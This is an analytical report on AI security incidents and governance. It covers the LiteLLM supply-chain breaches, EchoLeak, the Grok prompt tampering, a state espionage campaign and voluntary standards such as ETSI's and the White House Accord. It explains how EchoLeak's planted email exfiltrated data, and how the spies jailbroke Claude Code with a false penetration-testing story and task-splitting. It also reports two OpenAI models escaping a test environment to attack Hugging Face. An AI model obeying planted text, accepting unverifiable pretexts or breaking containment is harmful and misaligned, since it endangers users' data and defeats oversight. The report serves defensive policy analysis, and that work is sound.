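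Answers also varied by job. Chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among their biggest worries, while security officers' top three were ransomware, supply-chain disruption and software flaws. Security officers deal with attacks more directly, so their ranking may be closer to current losses, while chief executives may be thinking further ahead. When asked which security issue in generative AI concerned them most, only 13 percent of all respondents chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves. Data leaks and attackers' use of AI were both much more common answers.

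In the survey, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37 percent to 64 percent in a year. This counts against the critics because it suggests many companies are paying attention, though the survey doesn't establish whether laws, customers or fear of attack prompted them. The process may also be minimal. Only 40 percent of organisations said they review their tools periodically, and 24 percent said they review them once.

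Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed organisations about their experience rather than their opinions, and 32 percent said that they had faced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This is better evidence that attacks occur, but the figure combines very different events. A company would presumably answer yes whether a customer had tried to make its chatbot swear or an intruder had used the chatbot to steal its records. The figure also does not show how many attacks each organisation faced or how many succeeded.

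### Expert rankings and recorded incidents

In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released the latest edition of its list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first, as it had in earlier editions. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking depended only on the number of incidents.

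Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75 percent of the list's ranking and incident data for 25 percent. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Some of these databases record harm from AI of any kind, so the incidents include cases with no attacker. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the top by number of incidents, and a model can produce it without an attacker.

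OWASP explains the gap by saying that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if companies kept successful attacks quiet or attackers preferred easier methods. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many attacks companies had blocked and how much they had spent on blocking them, and the public databases don't record either. OWASP found that the votes and the incidents agreed closely for leaks of sensitive information, which came second. The evidence therefore supports the critics' warnings about leaks in general better than their claims about how many of those leaks prompt injection has caused.

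### The 340 percent figure

Many websites claim that prompt injection attacks have risen by 340 percent in a year, but they attribute the figure to different sources. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* credits OWASP's "2026 LLM Security Report" and calls prompt injection the fastest-growing category of cyberattack in the world. Kelly, writing for the company Waxell, credits a report from the Center for Internet Security. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes the figure to OrcaRouter's researchers. AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* lists it as a key finding from its own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents.

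No known primary document gives the two totals behind the percentage. OWASP is an unlikely source because it says few incidents have been recorded. CIS published a report on prompt injection, and its announcement describes cases of stolen data and unauthorised actions, but it is unconfirmed whether the 340 percent figure comes from that report. It is much more likely that most of these websites copied the figure from one another or from a common source than that several teams arrived at it independently.

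Even a genuine 340 percent increase could mean very different things. The new total would be 4.4 times the old one, so a company that recorded 5 attacks one year and 22 the next could accurately report that increase. So could a company that had twice as many customers and a new detector that caught 2.2 times as many of the same attacks.

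## Case reports of breaches and what failed in each

Detailed reports of single breaches sometimes show how an attacker got in or which protection failed, which counts and surveys rarely do. The best-documented breaches only partly match the critics' picture of manipulated AI. Twice in 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to put malicious code into software that connects companies to AI models, but nobody has shown that they interfered with the models. In 2025, an insider rewrote a public chatbot's instructions, and a group of spies got a model to help them by lying about who they were. The best-known hijacking of a workplace assistant through planted text was a demonstration by researchers.

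### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Companies often give it their access keys for all of those services, so an attacker who gets into LiteLLM can collect many keys at once.

The March attack began with a different product, a security scanner called Trivy. According to Trend Micro (2026), an attacker exploited a badly configured automated process in late February and stole a credential from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that the attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to copy the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called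 TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy, a security scanner, in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, list three weaknesses in that pipeline. It did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner did not need those credentials, so giving it access to them violated the principle of least privilege.

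On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry programmers use to install Python software. Dholakia and Jaff present the link to Trivy as their current understanding. The security company BoostSecurity writes in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that the exact machine and route of the theft are unconfirmed.

The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. Many companies would have installed it without choosing to, because their software automatically fetched the newest version of LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. Customers running LiteLLM's official packaged server were not affected, because that server used exact, preset versions of its components.

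A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The code kept starting new copies of itself, and about 11,000 of them severely slowed the laptop of Callum McMahon, who works at FutureSearch. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that the agent's first answer was that the activity was not malware, and that it identified the malicious package only after he kept asking.

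In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the LiteLLM attack and linked its contents to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) also reports a similar count by another company, CloudSEK, which stressed that it had counted exposed organisations, not confirmed breaches. The researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine. Many of the files contain working secrets but nothing that identifies their owner, so some companies may not know they have lost anything. It is not known how many of these credentials the thieves used.

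### How long the March packages were available

Published accounts of how long the compromised LiteLLM packages could be downloaded from PyPI range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, when it believed PyPI had quarantined the packages (blocked further downloads). Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours and puts the quarantine at roughly 13:38. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

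PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and its timings fit FutureSearch's own log better than FutureSearch's estimate does. At 11:58, 33 minutes after FutureSearch's estimated quarantine time, McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious package and emailed PyPI's security team. PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from 10:39. Counted from the same upload time, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11.

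The correction matters because a company that installed LiteLLM at 12:30 and trusted the 46-minute figure would wrongly conclude that it was safe. LiteLLM advised customers to check any installation made before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. But in August, Hudson Rock's co-founder was still describing a window of roughly 40 minutes.

The download counts also differ mostly because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, less than a third of the actual period, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day, and one of the two versions ran its malicious code only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM.

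### LiteLLM, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its packages and, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, allowed only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, to publish them. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which accepts uploads from a project's approved release process instead of from anyone who holds a long-lived key. FutureSearch had argued that this system would have prevented the attack.

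The October attack started on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes LiteLLM's own analysis, reports that the team noticed the error and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the system and found a credential for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed a credential to propose changes to the code, but this one belonged to an owner of the whole organisation and had no limits. It gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository, and from there the attacker obtained two engineers' credentials.

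The rule about the office laptop might still have stopped a release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week. The company wanted to send customers bug fixes every day, so it let any two engineers start and approve releases. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen account to start a release and another to approve it. A third account deleted the process's records, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* describes.

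LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. Trusted Publishers could not block the upload because it came from LiteLLM's release process. The requirement for two engineers was formally met because one attacker controlled both accounts. An auditor checking only whether these protections existed would have found most of them in place.

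The package stayed on PyPI for a little under two hours, and the security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Unlike in March, the compromise also affected LiteLLM's official packaged server, because the same pipeline produced both. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a component for loading further code from outside.

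About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker began testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victims' expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and permissions in a victim's account. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and nobody had identified the attacker.

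LiteLLM initially suspected that the October attack exploited a recently patched software flaw, but two days later traced it to the May key. Databases that record an incident in its first week can therefore list the wrong cause.

### What the LiteLLM cases say about AI

No published account of either incident shows that a model's behaviour changed. The attackers stole credentials, and in October they tested whether some of them gave access to models. LiteLLM passes prompts and answers between applications and models, so malicious code in it could in principle alter them, but no investigator has reported that this happened. The two cases are strong evidence of supply-chain attacks on AI software, but they don't show prompt injection or data poisoning.

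The March attackers did not concentrate on AI either. TeamPCP also attacked tools from Checkmarx, a company that checks software for flaws, and probably JavaScript packages. The methods would have worked against any popular library with the same weaknesses. AI mattered mainly because of the keys that LiteLLM holds.

Beaumont blamed companies for rushing to release AI while neglecting ordinary software security, which supports part of the critics' argument about careless growth. LiteLLM's conduct between the two attacks does not clearly support either side. The first breach prompted the company to spend money on security without waiting for a law to require it, as opponents of regulation would predict. Seven months later, an uncancelled key and a temporary exception made for customers' convenience undid much of that work.

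Customers could easily have protected themselves from both releases with a "cooldown", a setting recommended by PyPI that makes a computer ignore any package version less than, say, three days old. Both malicious releases were gone within three hours. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them. It also works only if somebody finds the malware during the delay, and in March the first warning came from a person who had installed it.

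### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws) came much closer to the attack that critics of AI agents fear. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and company files. They reported it privately in early 2025, and it became public in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

Suppose the architecture firm used the vulnerable version. An attacker would email an architect a message with instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft's injection filter would let the message through. Nothing would happen until the architect asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot would then search the firm's mail and files, and place the hostile email in its context beside confidential documents.

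The planted text contained instructions for the model to put private information from the context into a web address in its answer. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them. The address pointed to an image, which the user's browser tried to load automatically, so the information could leave without the user clicking anything. Another rule restricted images to approved sites, but the researchers got around it by going through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

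Three protections failed because each covered most cases but not all. The underlying weakness was what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The only known attackers were researchers, who gained nothing from the attack. Microsoft found no affected customers, which is reassuring, but that finding is based on its own records, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone else discovered the flaw first. The demonstration also does not show how often the attack would have worked against ordinary users, who might never have asked a question that led the AI to retrieve the hostile email.

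Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. But the flaw remained open for several months after the researchers reported it.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, after being manipulated, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball.

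According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed the usual review. If xAI's account is right, the attacker needed no technical trick. A person with permission to edit the system prompt can redirect a model more reliably than a stranger who hides text in an email, and the change reaches every user at once.

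It was the second such change in three months. In February an employee had instructed Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed the employee for acting without approval. Review of prompt changes offered little protection because employees could skip it. After the May incident xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

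The person responsible controlled a widely used chatbot's answers on one subject for part of a day. xAI did not publicly name the person or explain the motive, and no outside investigator confirmed its account. This matters because if a manager approved the change, the case was a bad product decision rather than manipulation by an insider. People noticed the change within hours because the answers were strange. An instruction to recommend one company's products slightly more often might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

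### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state.

The operators had to get past Claude's training to refuse such work. They told the model that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity company and testing a client's defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords and data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

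The spies had jailbroken a model they were using themselves, so the attack did not depend on the targeted organisations using AI. Better protection against hostile emails in those organisations' own AI assistants would have made no difference.

Claude's refusals and Anthropic's account monitoring both failed at first. The refusals depended on a description of the work that Claude could not verify, and each request revealed too little of the whole plan. The monitoring eventually caught the campaign, and Anthropic then banned the accounts and notified victims. Stricter refusals would also block some genuine security testers, who make many of the same requests. Checking customers' identities might distinguish testers from attackers better than judging each request by its wording.

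The spies got into a small number of the targets. They might have achieved more if Claude had been more reliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check its account. The deception of the model is well described, but Anthropic is still the main source for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90 percent estimate.

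### Demonstrations and real attacks

In a January 2026 review, Brodt, Schneier and others examined 36 studies and incidents involving "promptware", their name for planted instructions that behave like malicious software. They found at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more of the seven stages described earlier, which run from the first injection to theft or damage. EchoLeak counts as promptware, but the LiteLLM attacks do not, because neither needed a model to follow an instruction.

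The review is good evidence that injections can do more than produce a strange answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often criminals attempt them, because many of the attacks it covers are researchers' demonstrations. In one, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the instructions could make it open Zoom and stream video from the user's camera.

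We can't treat 21 out of 36 as an estimate of a rate either, because the reviewers chose prominent cases, and an attack with several stages is more likely to become prominent than one that fails at the first. The list of demonstrations may be growing because more researchers are looking, or because companies have released more agents for them to test, rather than because crime is growing.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that an add-on installed in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The Claude extension ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but did not check that the click was real, so another add-on could fake one. The fault was in ordinary software, and the model received no sign that the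 request was not the user's.

Real attempts to plant instructions include the memory-altering buttons that Microsoft found and the hostile web pages that Google found, but neither study established how much harm resulted. In the two LiteLLM attacks and the espionage campaign, outsiders did gain something, using stolen credentials or a false story. *Beyond Predictable Paths* found that attackers prefer familiar methods, and these three cases fit that finding, though they are too few to prove it.

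### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Containment failed during OpenAI's own test. The incident belongs in a different category because no malicious outsider had planted instructions, stolen a key or deceived the models.

Filtering hostile emails or cancelling leaked keys doesn't stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own, but limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage whether or not an attacker is involved.

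### Root causes and missing cases

The table gives the main failure in each case. For EchoLeak it describes what researchers demonstrated.

| Case | Who acted | Main failure | Result | Did someone manipulate a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Criminal group | An unpinned scanner could probably read permanent publishing credentials | Stolen credentials linked to about 2,500 organisations | Not shown |
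| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unidentified attacker | Nobody cancelled an exposed key, and the company had relaxed its release rule | Stolen credentials, some tested for access to AI models | Not shown |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | Hostile email and private files shared a context with a route out | Proof that data theft was possible | Yes, in a demonstration |
| Grok, May 2025 | An insider, according to xAI | An employee could bypass review of the system prompt | Political messages in unrelated answers | Yes |
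| Espionage campaign, 2025 | State-backed group, according to Anthropic | The model accepted a false purpose, and monitoring caught the campaign late | Access to a small number of about 30 targets | Yes, through a jailbreak |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models, during a test | The test environment did not contain them | Attack on an outside company | No |

Most of these failures have well-known remedies, such as cancelling exposed keys promptly, limiting what each credential can do, and preventing anyone from changing a live system alone. EchoLeak is harder to prevent with such measures because the assistant has to read outside mail to be useful. The espionage campaign is even harder to prevent because the deceptive requests resembled legitimate work.

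The proportions in the table are not a reliable guide to how common each kind of attack is, because cases become public for reasons that have little to do with frequency. McMahon noticed the March malware because it crashed his laptop, and Trend Micro concluded that better-written code would have gone unnoticed. Grok's answers appeared on a public website. Security researchers publish their discoveries partly to build their reputations, while companies that lose data often prefer to keep quiet.

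The bias probably hides some kinds of attack more than others. Investigators can recognise a stolen password in a criminal's archive, but to show that a planted email caused an assistant to leak a document, they would need a record of what the model had read, which the company may never have kept. Such a leak might be mistaken for an employee's error or go unnoticed. The shortage of confirmed injection thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, although it does not justify assuming that many hidden thefts exist.

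## Voluntary standards and company commitments

Most of the failures in those case reports had well-known remedies, and governments have written many of these remedies into voluntary standards. The most detailed standard deals fairly well with poisoned data and insecure components, but it offers less against planted instructions because it doesn't define how well a system has to resist them. AI companies' best-known promise, the White House Accord of September 2026, mostly concerns models that misbehave on their own and hardly deals with outsiders who manipulate them.

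### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, intending it as the basis for an international standard. That December, ETSI, a European standards body, adopted a nearly identical text as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). The ETSI standard has formal standing across Europe, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

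Both texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. But a company has to meet a text's requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows that text, and no company has to make that claim.

The 13 principles follow an AI system from design to disposal:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff about threats to AI; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible |
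| Development | Track and protect data, models and other assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform and support users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

Most principles name the parties mainly responsible. If the architecture firm bought its assistant from a supplier, the supplier would be the developer and the firm would be the "system operator". A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the system operators, who must then tell their users. If David C and Schneier are right that developers can't fully fix prompt injection, every email assistant supplier that follows the standard should already be warning its customers about the problem.

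The content seems to have caused little controversy. In a 2024 consultation, 80 percent of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures may not reflect the views of companies in general.

### Poisoned data

In its provision on poisoning, ETSI assumes that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where their public training data came from and how they obtained and used it. It also recommends that they record each page's address and when they collected it.

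If a researcher finds that someone bought a lapsed domain and filled it with poisoned text for two weeks in March, a developer with such records can check whether it collected pages from that domain during those weeks. Without them, it would have to search the model for a backdoor, which is much harder. The records help only once somebody has found the source, and they do not prevent poisoning. But most filters performed badly against poison designed to evade them, so keeping records is a sensible minimum, and it costs little compared with training a model.

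A company that downloads the finished model may not benefit. The standard recommends that developers share their documentation with operators but does not require it.

### Planted instructions

Both texts name indirect prompt injection only in their introductions. The most relevant requirement is that developers and operators design their systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this would rule out every model in the experiments described earlier. According to the standard, AI systems will remain riskier than other software even after a company has applied its controls. "Withstand" must therefore mean less than complete resistance, but the text doesn't specify an acceptable success rate for attacks, how skilled the attacker is, or how many tries the attacker gets.

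Under a more practical provision, an AI system may access other systems only as far as its function requires, and the developer and operator must assess the risk. If the architecture firm wanted its assistant only to summarise mail and draft replies, the assistant would have no permission to send anything, so a hostile email could not make it send a drawing to a stranger.

The provision is weaker if the firm wants the assistant to send files, because permission to send them then counts as necessary. An assistant that reads strangers' email, opens private folders and sends messages can then meet the standard once someone has assessed the risk. Meta's Rule of Two is stricter because it would require supervision of that assistant.

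The testing rules have a similar weakness. Developers have to test every system's security before release, but the standard only recommends using independent testers, and it does not mention attackers who adapt to the defence. It recommends regular threat reviews and new tests after a major update. It does not call for repeating the tests when attackers get better models, although Kurakin and colleagues found that this alone can make an unchanged system much easier to hijack.

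### Software components

A company has to assess the security of an outside component before using it. If the component is poorly documented or poorly secured, the operator also has to justify using it in writing, share that justification with users, and take measures to reduce the risk. Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which lets the recipient check whether the file has changed since the developer released it.

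These rules would probably not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. The company's own release process built and signed the malicious version, so a hash from that process would have matched it. LiteLLM also looked like a well-documented product with better security than most, so a customer would have had little reason to write a special justification. Fixing the version in use or waiting before installing new releases would have protected customers. ETSI's general requirement to follow secure supply-chain processes could include both measures, but the standard mentions neither. ETSI also publishes a guide with examples and a document on assessing compliance, so an auditor would not have to rely on the standard alone.

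The standard would have helped more at LiteLLM itself, because it requires developers to separate their development environments and apply least privilege in them. LiteLLM's build process did not meet this requirement before the March attack.

### American work on agent security

The American work focuses more closely on agents, but less of it is finished. In January 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request covered agents that read hostile material, poisoned models, and models that take harmful actions without any attacker. CAISI also asked how to measure an agent's security and how to limit and monitor its access. It said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published an overview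 of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

In February, CAISI had started a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a mail server cannot tell an agent and its user apart if the agent logs in with the user's password. If the agent has its own identity, the server can give it fewer permissions and record what it did. The announcement also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the programme's aims, so the government expects it to promote the industry as well as protect the public.

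NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises security evaluations that consumers can use to compare agents. These could help with the used-car problem described earlier, in which buyers can't tell secure assistants from insecure ones. They would also give developers a commercial reason to improve security, provided that the evaluators kept inventing new attacks.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents working together, but these versions were still in development in August 2026. So far, CAISI's hijacking tests, including its part in the public competition, have produced more definite results than the standards work.

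### Advice from Britain's cyber agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published further advice in May and August 2026, covering least privilege, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) and the ability to halt an agent. The advice goes further than ETSI's standard, which recommends building in human oversight but has no specific provision for stopping an agent that is already running.

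The breaches described earlier suggest how much each measure might achieve. Least privilege would have made a large difference at LiteLLM in October, where the agents' credential had no limits. Sandboxes help if they contain the agent, but two OpenAI models broke out of theirs in July. The ability to halt an agent helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. It could interrupt an operation that lasts for days, but an assistant hijacked as the EchoLeak researchers demonstrated could leak a document in a single answer, before anyone could react.

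### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. A developer at level 1 can probably keep its weights from amateurs, and one at level 2 can keep them from professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state agencies. Level 5 is for those agencies' highest-priority operations.

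The scale is more informative than ETSI's standard because it names the attacker, while ETSI's requires only "proportionate" protection for confidential weights. Companies have used the scale to set targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, recommended a level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has reached its target, partly because a full description of its defences would help attackers.

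The levels measure protection against theft, which is only indirectly related to manipulation. A thief who has the weights can remove the model's safety training. He can also compute attacks on that exact model without sending the developer any messages, instead of relying on attacks developed on a weaker model. But a developer could reach level 5 and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

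### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement on frontier models, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

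The Accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date to review compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined anything.

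The voluntary agreement's internal controls address hacking by the AI models themselves. The text commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) instead describes the controls as a way to thwart hacking attempts. The December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), also focuses on hacking by models. This focus is a response to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, including four cases at Anthropic.

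None of the four layers mentions outside attackers, but the Accord's introduction could be read as offering some protection against them. It commits the companies to controls that make their technology behave "as intended", and an agent that follows a stranger's planted instruction is not doing that. An auditor who took the phrase seriously might test for prompt injection. It would be much harder to interpret the text as requiring companies to trace training data, cancel leaked keys or protect weights from thieves. Companies' 2023 pledges to the Biden administration did include protecting unreleased weights from intruders and insiders.

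The omission is odd because the government takes such threats seriously. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force, called commercial and state espionage "realities" in an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He spoke after the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The task force may still correct the omission. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after the task force's creation on 4 October, or around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

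The Accord also covers only companies that develop frontier models, and only six of those. Microsoft, whose Copilot had the EchoLeak flaw, did not sign. Neither did the many companies that connect models to their own mail and files, where much of the danger arises. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly argues in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that government agencies need to consider what data a system can access and how to contain the damage when it fails. Illumio sells tools for containing breaches, so Barlet has an interest in making this argument, but the case reports support it.

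### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary standards and commitments. The British government opened its consultation in May 2024, and a European standard existed 19 months later. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

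Voluntary standards and commitments are also easier to revise than laws, which partly answers the worry that governments will make the wrong methods permanent. ETSI's standard does not prescribe a particular filter, so a company can replace one that attackers have learned to evade and still comply. Companies also know things that officials don't, and an outsider drafting rules for agents would struggle to judge which restrictions make a product safer and which just make it useless.

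A company's voluntary promise can acquire legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the testing that companies promised in 2023 would generate documents the commission could use as evidence. Contracts can have a similar effect. ETSI's standard recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow it too, so one large customer could get many suppliers to adopt it.

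### The objections

Both routes work best when the promise is specific. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, spent years negotiating security agreements that by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the Accord's companies "believe" they "should" adopt the controls, and that nobody can prove such a statement false. He finds that they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. He is slightly too harsh, because the companies also state in the Accord that they "are committed to doing this". But the Accord does not define what they would have to do, and Luiza Jarovsky notes in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that it leaves both "alignment" and "robust internal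 controls" undefined.

The companies can therefore largely decide how they are audited. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they set the scope and scale of their own oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. One company's auditor might spend a month trying to hijack its agents while another's reads through its policies, and both companies would have met their commitments.

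Martin also objects that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. The hypothetical developer from earlier would lose 1.8 million dollars a year by paying for security that would benefit society. A pledge would change its decision only if breaking the pledge cost it at least that much, for instance in lost customers. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance each year of discovering that it had broken the pledge, discovery would have to cost it at least 18 million dollars.

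Publishing the audits would raise the chance of discovery and make the pledge more effective, even without a fine. But under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers calls for publication. The auditors may also not see enough to judge a company properly. Bill Wright of the data-management company Everpure told MeriTalk that they need records of what data a company used to train its models, how the models changed and what they did in use.

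Secrecy is a bigger problem in the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government examines powerful models before release. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the tests for deciding which models qualify are classified, and that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. She accepts that publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a reason to keep the details of the tests secret, but not the rules of the process. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework itself.

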